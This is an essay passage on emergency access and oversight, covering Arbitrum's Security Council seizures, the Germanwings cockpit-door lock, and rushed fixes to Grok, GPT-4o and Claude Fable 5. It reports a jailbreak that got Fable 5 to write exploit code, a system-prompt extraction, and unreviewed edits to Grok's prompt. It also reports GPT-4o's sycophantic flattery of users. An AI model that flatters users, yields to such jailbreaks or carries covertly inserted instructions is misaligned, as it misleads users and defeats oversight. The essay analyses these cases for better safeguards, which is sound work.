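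In June 2022 Beanstalk Farms (2022) published a new procedure. Votes would depend on what people held when the proposal opened, so a later loan would add no votes. A proposal could still pass early, after 24 hours, with more than two-thirds in favour, but a group of people with a shared wallet would now carry out the result. Goverland, a site that tracks such votes, records that the group need not follow a vote that a flash loan has compromised. Under Beanstalk's later rules, the group can make an emergency repair without a vote if it notifies the public on Discord. Beanstalk moved emergency power from anyone with enough tokens to a few named key holders. The key holders can check whether an emergency is real, which the old function couldn't do, but users have to trust them.

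### Arbitrum's nine of twelve

Arbitrum One handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on Ethereum for its security. Holders of its ARB token make up the ArbitrumDAO, which votes on changes to the software. Such a vote takes at least 42 days from first poll to execution, which is far too long to wait to fix a flaw that a thief could exploit immediately.

*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* gives a Security Council of 12 elected members the power to change the software immediately if nine of them approve. The council may do this only in "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise one of the DAO's blockchains. Afterwards it must publish a full report on what it did and why that was justified. The DAO can vote to reduce or abolish this power.

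No Council member can use the emergency power alone, so it isn't break-glass access. It resembles the emergency route to Google's foundational services, where a colleague still has to agree. In an emergency, the Council can skip the waiting period but still needs nine approvals, the same number as for routine maintenance. OpenZeppelin's *Constitutional AIP* reviewed the change that raised the routine requirement from seven. Beanstalk's rule also shortened the wait, but it relied on a vote that a stranger could buy. A thief can't borrow a seat on the Council but could steal a member's key.

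The constitution also addresses the weakness at Ronin by advising that no more than three members come from one organization or group. Three members can't provide the nine required signatures on their own, and they can't block the other nine members, though four could. An organization at this limit would have three of the nine signatures it needed, whereas Sky Mavis had four of five.

A large quorum can be slow, however, and the Council's record is mixed. At 12:23 p.m. on 13 October 2025, it learned of a bug that could have made computers on the network disagree about transactions. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that 11 of the 12 members were available to join a call arranged 22 minutes later, and that the fix took effect at 2:30 p.m. Just over two hours is quick for nine people checking a change to a financial system, but it would be much too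 slow for the engineer whose chat assistant is giving lethal advice about insulin.

Requiring nine approvers instead of one does not necessarily make a lockout more likely. If each of the Council's twelve members responds 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, at least nine will respond about 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single approver. But if each member responds only 75% of the time, the Council's chance of reaching nine falls to about 65%. A quorum this large therefore suits people who have agreed to be reachable rather than busy executives.

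Nine signatures are also less independent than they look if all nine signers rely on the same description of what they are signing. Arbitrum's developers prepared the change in October 2025, and Council members had 42 minutes to check and sign it. The Council said that its members verified the change independently and that it was too simple to need an outside audit. That is believable for a one-line setting, but members would have to rely more on whoever prepared the change if it were a complicated repair.

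In May 2026 the Arbitrum Security Council used its emergency power, though the urgency is open to question. A flaw in the software that carries out the DAO's decisions would have let anyone block the DAO's most important votes from taking effect. The Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says that no funds were ever at risk, that an attacker's message would have had to wait seven days, and that the Council could have repaired the damage anyway. The Council fixed the flaw about 66 hours after first notice.

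The case for acting is stronger than the report suggests. The Council's non-emergency route takes about 18 days and is public, so a pending repair could have revealed the flaw to an attacker, who needed only a week to exploit it. Still, the Council could have waited and used its emergency power only if someone attempted the attack. It is debatable whether this was a true security emergency, and the Council itself made that judgment.

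On 2 October 2026 the Council acted on a still less definite threat, the possibility of attacks using AI. 채 (2026), in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*, reports that it blocked new programs written with Stylus, one of Arbitrum's programming tools, but let programs already in use keep running. That limit makes the measure easier to defend, since a false alarm would delay some developers without stopping anyone's existing business.

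### From repairs to seizures

The strongest objections concern actions in which the Council moved money. On Saturday 18 April 2026, thieves stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a project that lets people earn returns on ether. Some of the proceeds reached Arbitrum. Late on Monday 20 April, the Council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from the thief's address to one that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives that date, which fits the other accounts, but the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the move to 21 April.

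The Council didn't have the thief's key, so it changed the software that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, used the changed version to issue a transfer in the thief's name, and restored the original, all in one step. Griff Green, a Council member, said the group had debated the decision for hours, according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026). Nine members voted in favour, which is the number required. Bitcoinist takes this as a sign of division, but it doesn't show that the other three objected.

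Many people who replied to the report on Arbitrum's forum approved of the result but worried about the method. Robby Greenfield argued that the Council had shown it could impersonate any address that uses this part of the system. The Council had added and removed the function in a single transaction, but he asked what would prevent it from adding the function back for some other purpose. There is no technical barrier, so nine members could add it again whenever they agreed to.

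Another reply complained that there were no published criteria for using the power and asked for a mandatory report afterwards. The constitution already requires the report and limits the power to true security emergencies. A stronger complaint is that the constitution doesn't specify whether a theft from somebody else counts as an emergency, or how large it has to be. Its example of an emergency is a serious flaw in one of Arbitrum's own blockchains, and Arbitrum was working properly when the thief's money arrived. The example is introduced with "such as", so other emergencies can qualify. Under the constitution, Arbitrum's governance should also be neutral and shouldn't pick winners and losers.

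Supporters replied that waiting for a vote would have meant losing the money. They are almost certainly right, since a thief can move funds in minutes and a vote takes weeks. The Council's measure was also fairly restrained, because it froze the money and let the DAO decide who should receive it. If the Council had identified the wrong address, the DAO could have given the money back.

The freeze was meant to last until the next vote, but it turned the DAO into the holder of disputed property, a consequence that the Council's report doesn't mention. Investigators and others had linked the theft to North Korea, and people who had won court judgments against North Korea wanted to be paid from the frozen ether. Their lawyer used a forum post (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*) to serve the DAO with a restraining notice authorized by a federal court in New York. In early May almost 91% of votes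 favoured releasing the money to a fund set up to limit the damage from the theft. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that a court order of 1 May might still prevent the transfer.

The Council used the same method again on 30 October 2026. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an article written by AI under a human editor, reports that the Council took 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB from an address linked to a hack of Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) values this at about $30 million. Both Brooks's article and Liberal TR Haber's *Arbitrum Council Uses Upgrade Powers to Transfer Funds Linked to Binance Exploit* (2026) raise the same concerns about emergency powers and control over upgrades. CoinLab's *Arbitrum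 DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that 160.6 million ARB counted in favour in the later vote on giving the money to Binance, just above the 150 million needed for the vote to be valid.

The Council carried out two extraordinary rescues within about six months. Both seizures may well have been justified, but the second was easier to propose than the first because the method already existed and people had largely applauded it. Each accepted use can widen what members regard as an emergency, although a council that acts a few times a year won't slide into routine overuse as staff did at the Norwegian hospitals.

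The public report is a limited safeguard against this. Its advantages are that the Council explains itself to the people it serves and that anyone can inspect the transactions. The 2025 report also lists the members by name. However, the people who used the power write the explanation and choose when to publish it. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*, on repairs in September 2024, shows why some delay is necessary, since describing a flaw before fixing it would help attackers. But when the Council explains its own decision, that isn't after-the-fact review. Forum members can ask questions, and several asked good ones in April, but the constitution doesn't oblige anyone to answer. To remove a member early, the DAO needs five-sixths of the votes cast, with a turnout of at least 10% of eligible tokens.

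Greenfield asked for explicit limits on the power and an end date. ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, has a council with both. ENS's rules let the council cancel a malicious proposal but not propose or change anything itself. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, the proposal that created the council, set its authority to expire automatically after two years. Such a council could have stopped Beanstalk's proposal during the one-day wait, but it couldn't have repaired Arbitrum's software in two hours or frozen the KelpDAO money.

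## The cockpit door of Germanwings Flight 9525

An ENS proposal goes ahead unless the council vetoes it. Emergency access to an airliner's cockpit works similarly, with a wait of seconds instead of days. A crew member locked out in an emergency enters a code, and the door opens after the wait unless the pilot inside refuses. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, alone in the cockpit, kept the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

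The fullest account is *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator. BEA concluded that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, acted deliberately. It made eleven recommendations, mainly about pilots' medical care and certification, and did not recommend changing the door.

### How the lock worked

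After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that resist forced entry, small-arms fire and grenade shrapnel. Pilots had to be able to lock and unlock the door from either seat. A door that strong is dangerous if the pilots behind it lose consciousness, so the rules also required a way to enter from outside. Wired-Gov's *Factsheet on EU security measures in civil airliners* confirms that the European rules in force in March 2015 required this. Those rules didn't require a flight attendant to sit in the cockpit while a pilot took a break.

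Airlines could choose the lock's settings for each aircraft. This Airbus A320 had a keypad outside the cockpit and a switch between the pilots' seats, and they worked as follows.

| Action | Buzzer in the cockpit | Door |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside enters the routine code | Sounds for 1 second | Stays locked unless a pilot unlocks it |
| Someone outside enters the emergency code | Sounds for 15 seconds | Then unlocks for 5 seconds, unless a pilot refuses |
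| A pilot moves the switch to LOCK | Stops | Stays locked, and the keypad is dead for 5 minutes |
| A pilot moves the switch to UNLOCK | Stops | Unlocks at once |

The emergency code is for use when the pilot in the cockpit has collapsed. A pilot can refuse entry in case a hijacker has forced the code out of a flight attendant. The fifteen-second delay gives a healthy pilot time to check the camera picture of the area outside the door, and it does little harm if the pilot is unconscious.

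A pilot could also select LOCK before anyone asked to enter, and each new selection restarted the five minutes. One person could therefore keep the keypad disabled indefinitely by moving a switch every few minutes, without giving a reason or getting anyone's agreement.

### What happened at the door

The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24 (all times are UTC). Twenty-nine seconds later, the autopilot's target altitude changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting, and the aircraft began to descend. At 9:34:31 someone outside requested entry, sounding the buzzer for one second. Over the next six minutes the cockpit voice recorder picked up four calls from the cabin, repeated knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and finally violent blows on the door. The co-pilot answered none of them. The aircraft hit the ground at 9:41:06.

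BEA didn't establish that the captain entered the emergency code and the co-pilot refused it. The buzzer sounded only once during the descent, for one second, and BEA thought this was most probably a routine request. An emergency request would have set off the buzzer for 15 seconds unless the co-pilot cut it short, and BEA considered it extremely unlikely that he had done so within a second. Its analysts also couldn't identify the sound of the LOCK switch on the recording.

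Either nobody entered the emergency code, or someone tried to after the co-pilot had disabled the keypad, in which case the buzzer would have stayed silent. The second explanation is an inference, but it seems more likely because people desperate enough to beat on the door would presumably have tried the code.

Whichever is true, the co-pilot could block every way the captain had of getting in. If the captain had entered the emergency code at 9:34:31 and the co-pilot had had no power to refuse, the door would have unlocked at 9:34:46, with the aircraft at about 25,000 feet and more than six minutes before impact. The captain would then have had a chance to regain the controls.

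Investigators had to listen for the click of a switch, which is a weakness in the system. It should record refusals as well as emergency requests, but here the only trace of either was apparently sound.

An air traffic controller asked about the aircraft's altitude at 9:33:47, less than three minutes after the descent began, and civil controllers called the aircraft eleven times in all. The controllers were independent of the co-pilot and he couldn't silence them, but they couldn't open the door.

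On the flight to Barcelona that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, someone repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet during a descent that controllers had ordered. The settings didn't change the aircraft's path, and the BEA says they may have been a rehearsal. Nobody noticed this warning sign at the time. The aircraft transmitted its selected altitude, but French controllers' screens didn't yet display it.

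### Which side of the door to distrust

The lock receives a code from one side and perhaps a refusal from the other. It can't tell who is sending either.

| Inside | Outside, with the emergency code | What should happen | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious pilot | Crew member | Door opens | Door opens after 15 seconds |
| Loyal pilot | Hijacker | Door stays locked | Door stays locked if the pilot refuses |
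| Hostile pilot | Captain | Door opens | Door stays locked if the pilot refuses |
| Unconscious pilot | Hijacker | Door stays locked | Door opens after 15 seconds |

The lock receives the same signals whether a loyal pilot is refusing a hijacker or a hostile pilot is refusing the captain. The designers therefore had to give one side priority, and they chose the pilot inside. BEA wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". It found that the people who wrote and later refined the rules had assumed the threat came from outside and hadn't fully considered one from within.

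An earlier crash had already shown the risk from inside the cockpit by 2015. In November 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot was set to descend to the ground. The recorder captured knocking and calls from people trying to get in, and 33 people died.

Always letting in the person outside would have been dangerous too. In March 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight, left the cockpit and later tried to get back in with his code. The first officer, who had by then brought in an off-duty captain to help, asked the passengers to restrain the man at the door. If the lock had always admitted him, he might have returned to the controls.

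This is a strong objection to two alternatives that BEA considered. One was a fingerprint reader that would let pilots in even if the person inside objected, and the other was a key that a pilot would take when leaving the cockpit. Either would have saved the Germanwings captain time but would have let the JetBlue captain in. A hijacker could also seize the key or the pilot.

BEA's third idea was to move the reinforced door back so that the pilots' side included a lavatory. This is more promising because a pilot on a toilet break would stay behind the locked door and couldn't be shut out, though passengers would lose a lavatory. BEA rejected all three ideas because it judged that they would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and that hijacking was the greater threat. That may well be right, but BEA didn't estimate how likely it was that hijackers would attack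 or that one pilot would lock the other out.

### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, issued a one-page bulletin, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It recommended that airlines reassess the risk of a pilot leaving the cockpit and keep at least two authorized people there at all times, or take equivalent measures. The recommendation was temporary and not binding.

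The second person would usually be a flight attendant, who couldn't fly the aircraft but could open the door. The BEA added that another person's presence might interrupt the narrowed thinking common in people about to kill themselves. It also warned that the rule couldn't prevent every such act. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit and asked the relief co-pilot to pull up with him, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. The aircraft crashed and 217 people died.

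Many pilots disliked the rule. The European Cockpit Association's position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) complained that the measures introduced after the crash weren't based on a thorough assessment of threats and risks. EASA's *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) reports that respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned harm to security and safety, followed by extra work and stress for cabin crew. Individual pilots supplied 86% of the answers, so EASA also analysed a smaller, more balanced group of 268 that included airlines, national authorities and trade associations. In that group, 165 thought the recommendation was not effective and appropriate, 81 thought it was, and 22 had no opinion.

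A survey showing that a rule is unpopular provides little evidence about whether it works, and many of the respondents were the people who were meant to be watched under the rule. EASA cautioned that the answers might not be representative. Its task force had reported in July 2015 that airlines in many countries already used the procedure and that EASA knew of no incident caused by cabin crew in the cockpit.

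EASA (2016) nevertheless replaced the recommendation on 21 July of that year. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) reproduces the new text, which left each airline to assess the risk of a pilot being alone and decide whether to keep the two-person rule. Airlines were to consider their psychological screening, staff turnover and support for pilots in difficulty. In effect, an airline could again leave one pilot alone if it had good grounds to trust that pilot. Claros also questioned whether the two-person rule was practical, saying that flight attendants often learn to open the door in a five-minute exercise and then forget how.

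Ten years later, EASA again recommended having two people in the cockpit at all times, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), dated 18 May. It cited experience in countries that require the practice, such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had kept it voluntarily. EASA concluded that the extra person hadn't introduced risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out. The stated aim is now mainly to deal with a lone pilot becoming incapacitated, although EASA also cites the Germanwings crash.

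The new version assigns the second person to operate the door until the absent pilot returns, and it calls for training in communication, emergencies and recognizing an incapacitated pilot. This answers Claros's doubt, at least in principle. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and a national authority may accept a different arrangement if the airline documents that it is equally safe.

### One veto or several

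Under a delay with a veto, the system notifies whoever can refuse a request for access, then grants the request when the time runs out unless it has received a refusal. This is useful in an emergency because nobody has to answer. But it protects against a false emergency only if the person holding the veto is trustworthy and awake. A false request succeeds if that person is asleep or inattentive, much as Beanstalk's one-day delay passed without anyone working out what the proposal would do. If the person is hostile, a genuine request fails. A longer delay may help someone who is slow to notice, but it doesn't stop a hostile person from refusing.

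Sharing the veto can reduce both problems, depending on how many people must refuse to block a request. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder misses one false request in ten and wrongly blocks one genuine request in a hundred, and that their errors are independent.

| Who can refuse | False requests that succeed | Genuine requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three people | 0.1% | 3% |
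| Two people, who must both refuse | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three people, two of whom must refuse | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Letting any one of three people refuse is the best protection against an intruder, but it gives each of them the power that the Germanwings co-pilot had. Requiring two of the three to refuse protects better against both an intruder and a malicious refusal than giving one person the power to refuse. However, it takes longer, because two people have to see the notice and respond before the delay ends.

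A cockpit with a pilot and a flight attendant is closest to the case where both must refuse to open the door to keep someone out, since either of them can open it. A hostile pilot can no longer keep the captain out just by moving a switch. But an intruder now needs to deceive or frighten only one of two people, so the pilots' worry about security has some basis. In practice the two wouldn't judge independently, because an attendant would normally defer to the pilot. That helps when the pilot has recognized a hijacker, but does harm when the pilot claims that the captain outside is dangerous. The pilot could also physically stop the attendant from reaching the door.

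An organization that uses a delay with a veto has more options than a cockpit does. It can give the veto to people in different places who don't report to one another. It can also put conditions on refusing, such as a written reason, an alert to others and a time limit. The five-minute limit on the A320 achieved little because the same person could renew the refusal indefinitely, so a second refusal should require a second person.

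The Germanwings co-pilot was the only person who could refuse an attempt to take the controls away from him. If a company's staff ask for emergency access to stop an administrator from deleting data, that administrator shouldn't be able to refuse it. A company can write this into its rules if the request names the account to be stopped. The keypad outside the cockpit accepted only a code, so a request made there couldn't specify whom it was meant to stop.

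## Urgent changes to Grok, GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

An AI developer with a harmful model has at least four ways to act quickly, whereas the captain of the Germanwings flight could only try to open the door. Someone with bad intentions could misuse each of the four in a different way. The table applies them to the assistant that tells people with diabetes to skip their insulin.

| Urgent action | Effect on the insulin advice | How someone could misuse it |
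|---|---|---|
| Stop serving the model | Ends it, along with everything else people use the assistant for | Cause an outage |
| Restore an earlier version | Ends it if the earlier version didn't give such advice | Bring back a version with weaker protections |
| Change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives | May reduce it, for example by telling the model not to advise on doses | Make the model promote a view or hide a fact |
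| Change the safety filters, separate software that blocks dangerous requests and answers | Blocks the answers that the filters recognize | Give users abilities that the filters had blocked |

None of these four actions requires copying model weights. The engineer only sets which model, prompt or filter the servers use, so an emergency role can permit all four without giving access to the weights.

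xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had to act in a hurry on a model that was already in public use, and between them they took all four actions. None of them described a break-glass procedure in its public account. The cases are more useful as evidence of how long urgent changes take, who can order them and how they go wrong.

### Two unapproved changes to Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Latin Times quotes the instruction from a user's post of 23 February.

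Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had previously worked at OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the instruction would help, that code reviewers missed it, and that Musk was never involved. xAI removed the instruction once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025).

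If reviewers missed the change, xAI already had a second check, which failed. Babuschkin didn't say whether the reviewers approved the change without reading it closely or saw nothing wrong with it. An extra approver would help in the first case, but perhaps not in the second if everyone at the company hesitates to question an instruction that favours its owner.

The second change came less than three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours, the bot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which have little evidence behind them, when asked about unrelated subjects such as business software. xAI said the next day that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy, and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt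 changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company had investigated the change and reversed it.

Whoever circumvented xAI's review might have edited the live prompt directly, used an administrator's override, or invoked an emergency procedure when there was no emergency. These need different remedies, but xAI didn't say which it had found. VentureBeat noted that the company gave no names or technical details.

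It is also unclear on whose authority the person acted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that people began asking soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants meddled with its answers. In February, Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved, but xAI's statement in May didn't mention Musk. VentureBeat quotes replies from Grok blaming a "rogue employee" and casting doubt on Musk's responsibility, but these are worthless as evidence because a chatbot doesn't know who edited its prompt.

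xAI called the change "unauthorized" without saying who could have authorized it. If a senior executive can approve a political instruction alone, review protects users from junior employees but not from that executive.

### What xAI promised, and what outsiders can check

In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised more checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

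Outsiders can partly test the first promise, and they found a failure within about two months. In July 2025 xAI blamed a prompt for antisemitic output from Grok. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found that some of the text xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was publishing them by hand, and Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The omission may have been an oversight, but a public record can't serve as an independent alert if the person making a change can forget or decline to publish it.

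xAI has kept publishing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment from November of that year, found that the company regularly released the full text of its prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta offered no such transparency for their frontier systems. The prompts were still among the public projects on xAI's GitHub page as late as September 2026. This is a real advantage, since users caught the February instruction only because they could see it.

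But a published prompt doesn't show who approved it. xAI could show that the second promise works by having an employee try to change the live prompt alone and publishing the result, or by letting an outside auditor try. Its statement offered neither. The July episode doesn't show whether the promise works either, because reviewers might have approved the prompt that caused it. Outsiders still can't tell whether one xAI employee can change what Grok tells millions of people.

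### GPT-4o: two days to decide and one to roll back

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had rolled back the update but gives no times. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives enough detail to reconstruct the sequence.

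| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Released the update to users in stages | Deployment |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | Monitored usage and feedback, and concluded that something was wrong | Deciding |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm | Technical work, of unstated length |
| Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 | Restored the previous version | Technical work, about 24 hours |

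OpenAI describes its response as "immediate action", which is fair if measured from Sunday. A user who received bad advice on Friday waited about two days for any relief and about four for the old model to return.

OpenAI could have decided sooner, but approval to act quickly would not have helped until it knew it needed to act. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

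Neither account mentions an engineer waiting for a second signature. If the prompt change and the rollback had each taken an hour to approve, break-glass access would have saved two hours out of roughly four days, whereas a test that caught the problem before launch would have saved all four days. In the insulin example, by contrast, the engineer knows at 3 a.m. what is wrong and only the approver is missing.

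The four-minute rollback in that example may also be optimistic for a very large service. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI took about a day to replace the model to manage stability and avoid introducing new problems. Free users got the rollback first, overnight, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 29 April that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

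Emergency access that expires after an hour would have to be renewed 23 times to last through a rollback like this. Those renewals are unnecessary, because the engineer only needs permission to start the rollback and perhaps to halt it. The deployment system can do the rest after the engineer's access has ended.

The prompt change was a stopgap. OpenAI says it was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but the company published neither the prompt nor a measurement of how well the change worked. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing the prompt, and then compared it with the one in use after the rollback.

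A developer can quickly change every user's answers by rewriting a few sentences of a prompt, without training or replacing a model. That speed helped OpenAI on Sunday night, but it also helped whoever edited Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. An emergency role could let one person restore an earlier prompt that others have approved. Letting that person write a new prompt is riskier because it amounts to releasing an untested change.

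### Claude Fable 5: a stop ordered from outside

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work. Three days later Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

The trouble began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

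The next day Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. Reuters journalists saw a copy. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government hadn't made the order public.

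Lutnick's order didn't cover American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. If it had been able to separate American and foreign users in advance, it might have been able to cut off only the foreign users. Even then, the order would have barred the company's own foreign employees from its best models.

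### How fast Fable 5 went offline

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic didn't take them down. It argued that the jailbreak was simple and didn't reveal a flaw in Fable's safeguards, and that other models could do the same things.

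Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of the company's status notice, is timestamped 12:50 a.m. the next day, presumably in UTC, which would be 8:50 p.m. in Washington. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the telephone call and less than five hours after the letter.

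Anthropic hasn't said how it divided those last hours between legal advice, argument and technical work. The technical work extended beyond its own servers because Amazon's cloud service also sold access to the models. According to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had asked the service to revoke access for all users in all regions. A developer that sells through other companies therefore needs emergency contacts at each of them, or its shutdown will be incomplete.

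Very few people in the government had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He explained that a letter of this kind doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true if the call prompted the evaluation.

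### Who approved the return

Anthropic needed the government's agreement to bring the models back, and got it in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

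During those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

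Lutnick's letter also cited Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that the company agreed to work with the government on how it releases current and future models and to disclose any malicious activity involving these two models. Anthropic hasn't named the people inside the company who ordered the shutdown or approved the return, so its internal rules remain unknown.

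People disagree about whether the danger justified an 18-day stop. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

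The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what the jailbreak could do. But most of it comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to, and the company had a lot of money at stake. The government has not published its own evaluation. Nobody could have run all of these comparisons on Friday afternoon, so a short pause was easier to justify than one that lasted until the end of the month.

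### Why one person may stop a model but not restart it

If the on-call engineer stops a harmless model by mistake, users lose a service until someone notices and turns it back on, but restarting a dangerous model by mistake may get people hurt. An insider can also hardly stop a model in secret, since every user sees the outage at once. The February instruction in Grok's prompt left the service running, so it went unnoticed until a curious user found it.

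Once the model is off, the company has much less reason to skip approval, because the harmful answers have stopped and it can wait for a second person to wake up and review the evidence. The remaining pressure is mostly commercial. Anthropic's newest models went offline while it was preparing to go public, and Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to the company. A company in that position has a strong motive to believe it has solved the problem, which is a good reason to require approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the restart.

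An insider could also abuse a restart by stopping the model, waiting for complaints, and bringing it back with a different prompt or weaker filters while everyone is relieved to see it working. The company should therefore treat a restart as a new release, and the approver should compare what is about to run with what was running before.

Stopping a model also does some harm. Cybersecurity News reports that more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban on Fable and Mythos was hampering legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which softened the loss. Developers can prepare for a stop by keeping an older, approved model ready to take over, so that users get a less capable assistant instead of an error page.

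A slow restart makes people reluctant to stop. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a probability p that the reports of lethal advice are right. Let H be the harm that stopping would then prevent, after subtracting the cost of the outage. Let C be the cost to users of each hour without the model, and t the number of hours before someone reverses a mistaken stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)Ct

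Suppose H is as bad as ten hours of lost service. If the company can reverse a mistake within an hour, the engineer should stop the model whenever p is above about 9%. If reversing it takes a day, p has to be above 71%, and if it takes 18 days, above 98%. Lethal advice is presumably much worse than ten hours of lost service, which lowers all three thresholds, but they still rise with the time needed to reverse a mistake. A company that wants its staff to act on early warnings needs an approver on call for restarts, so that a false alarm interrupts service for no more than an hour.

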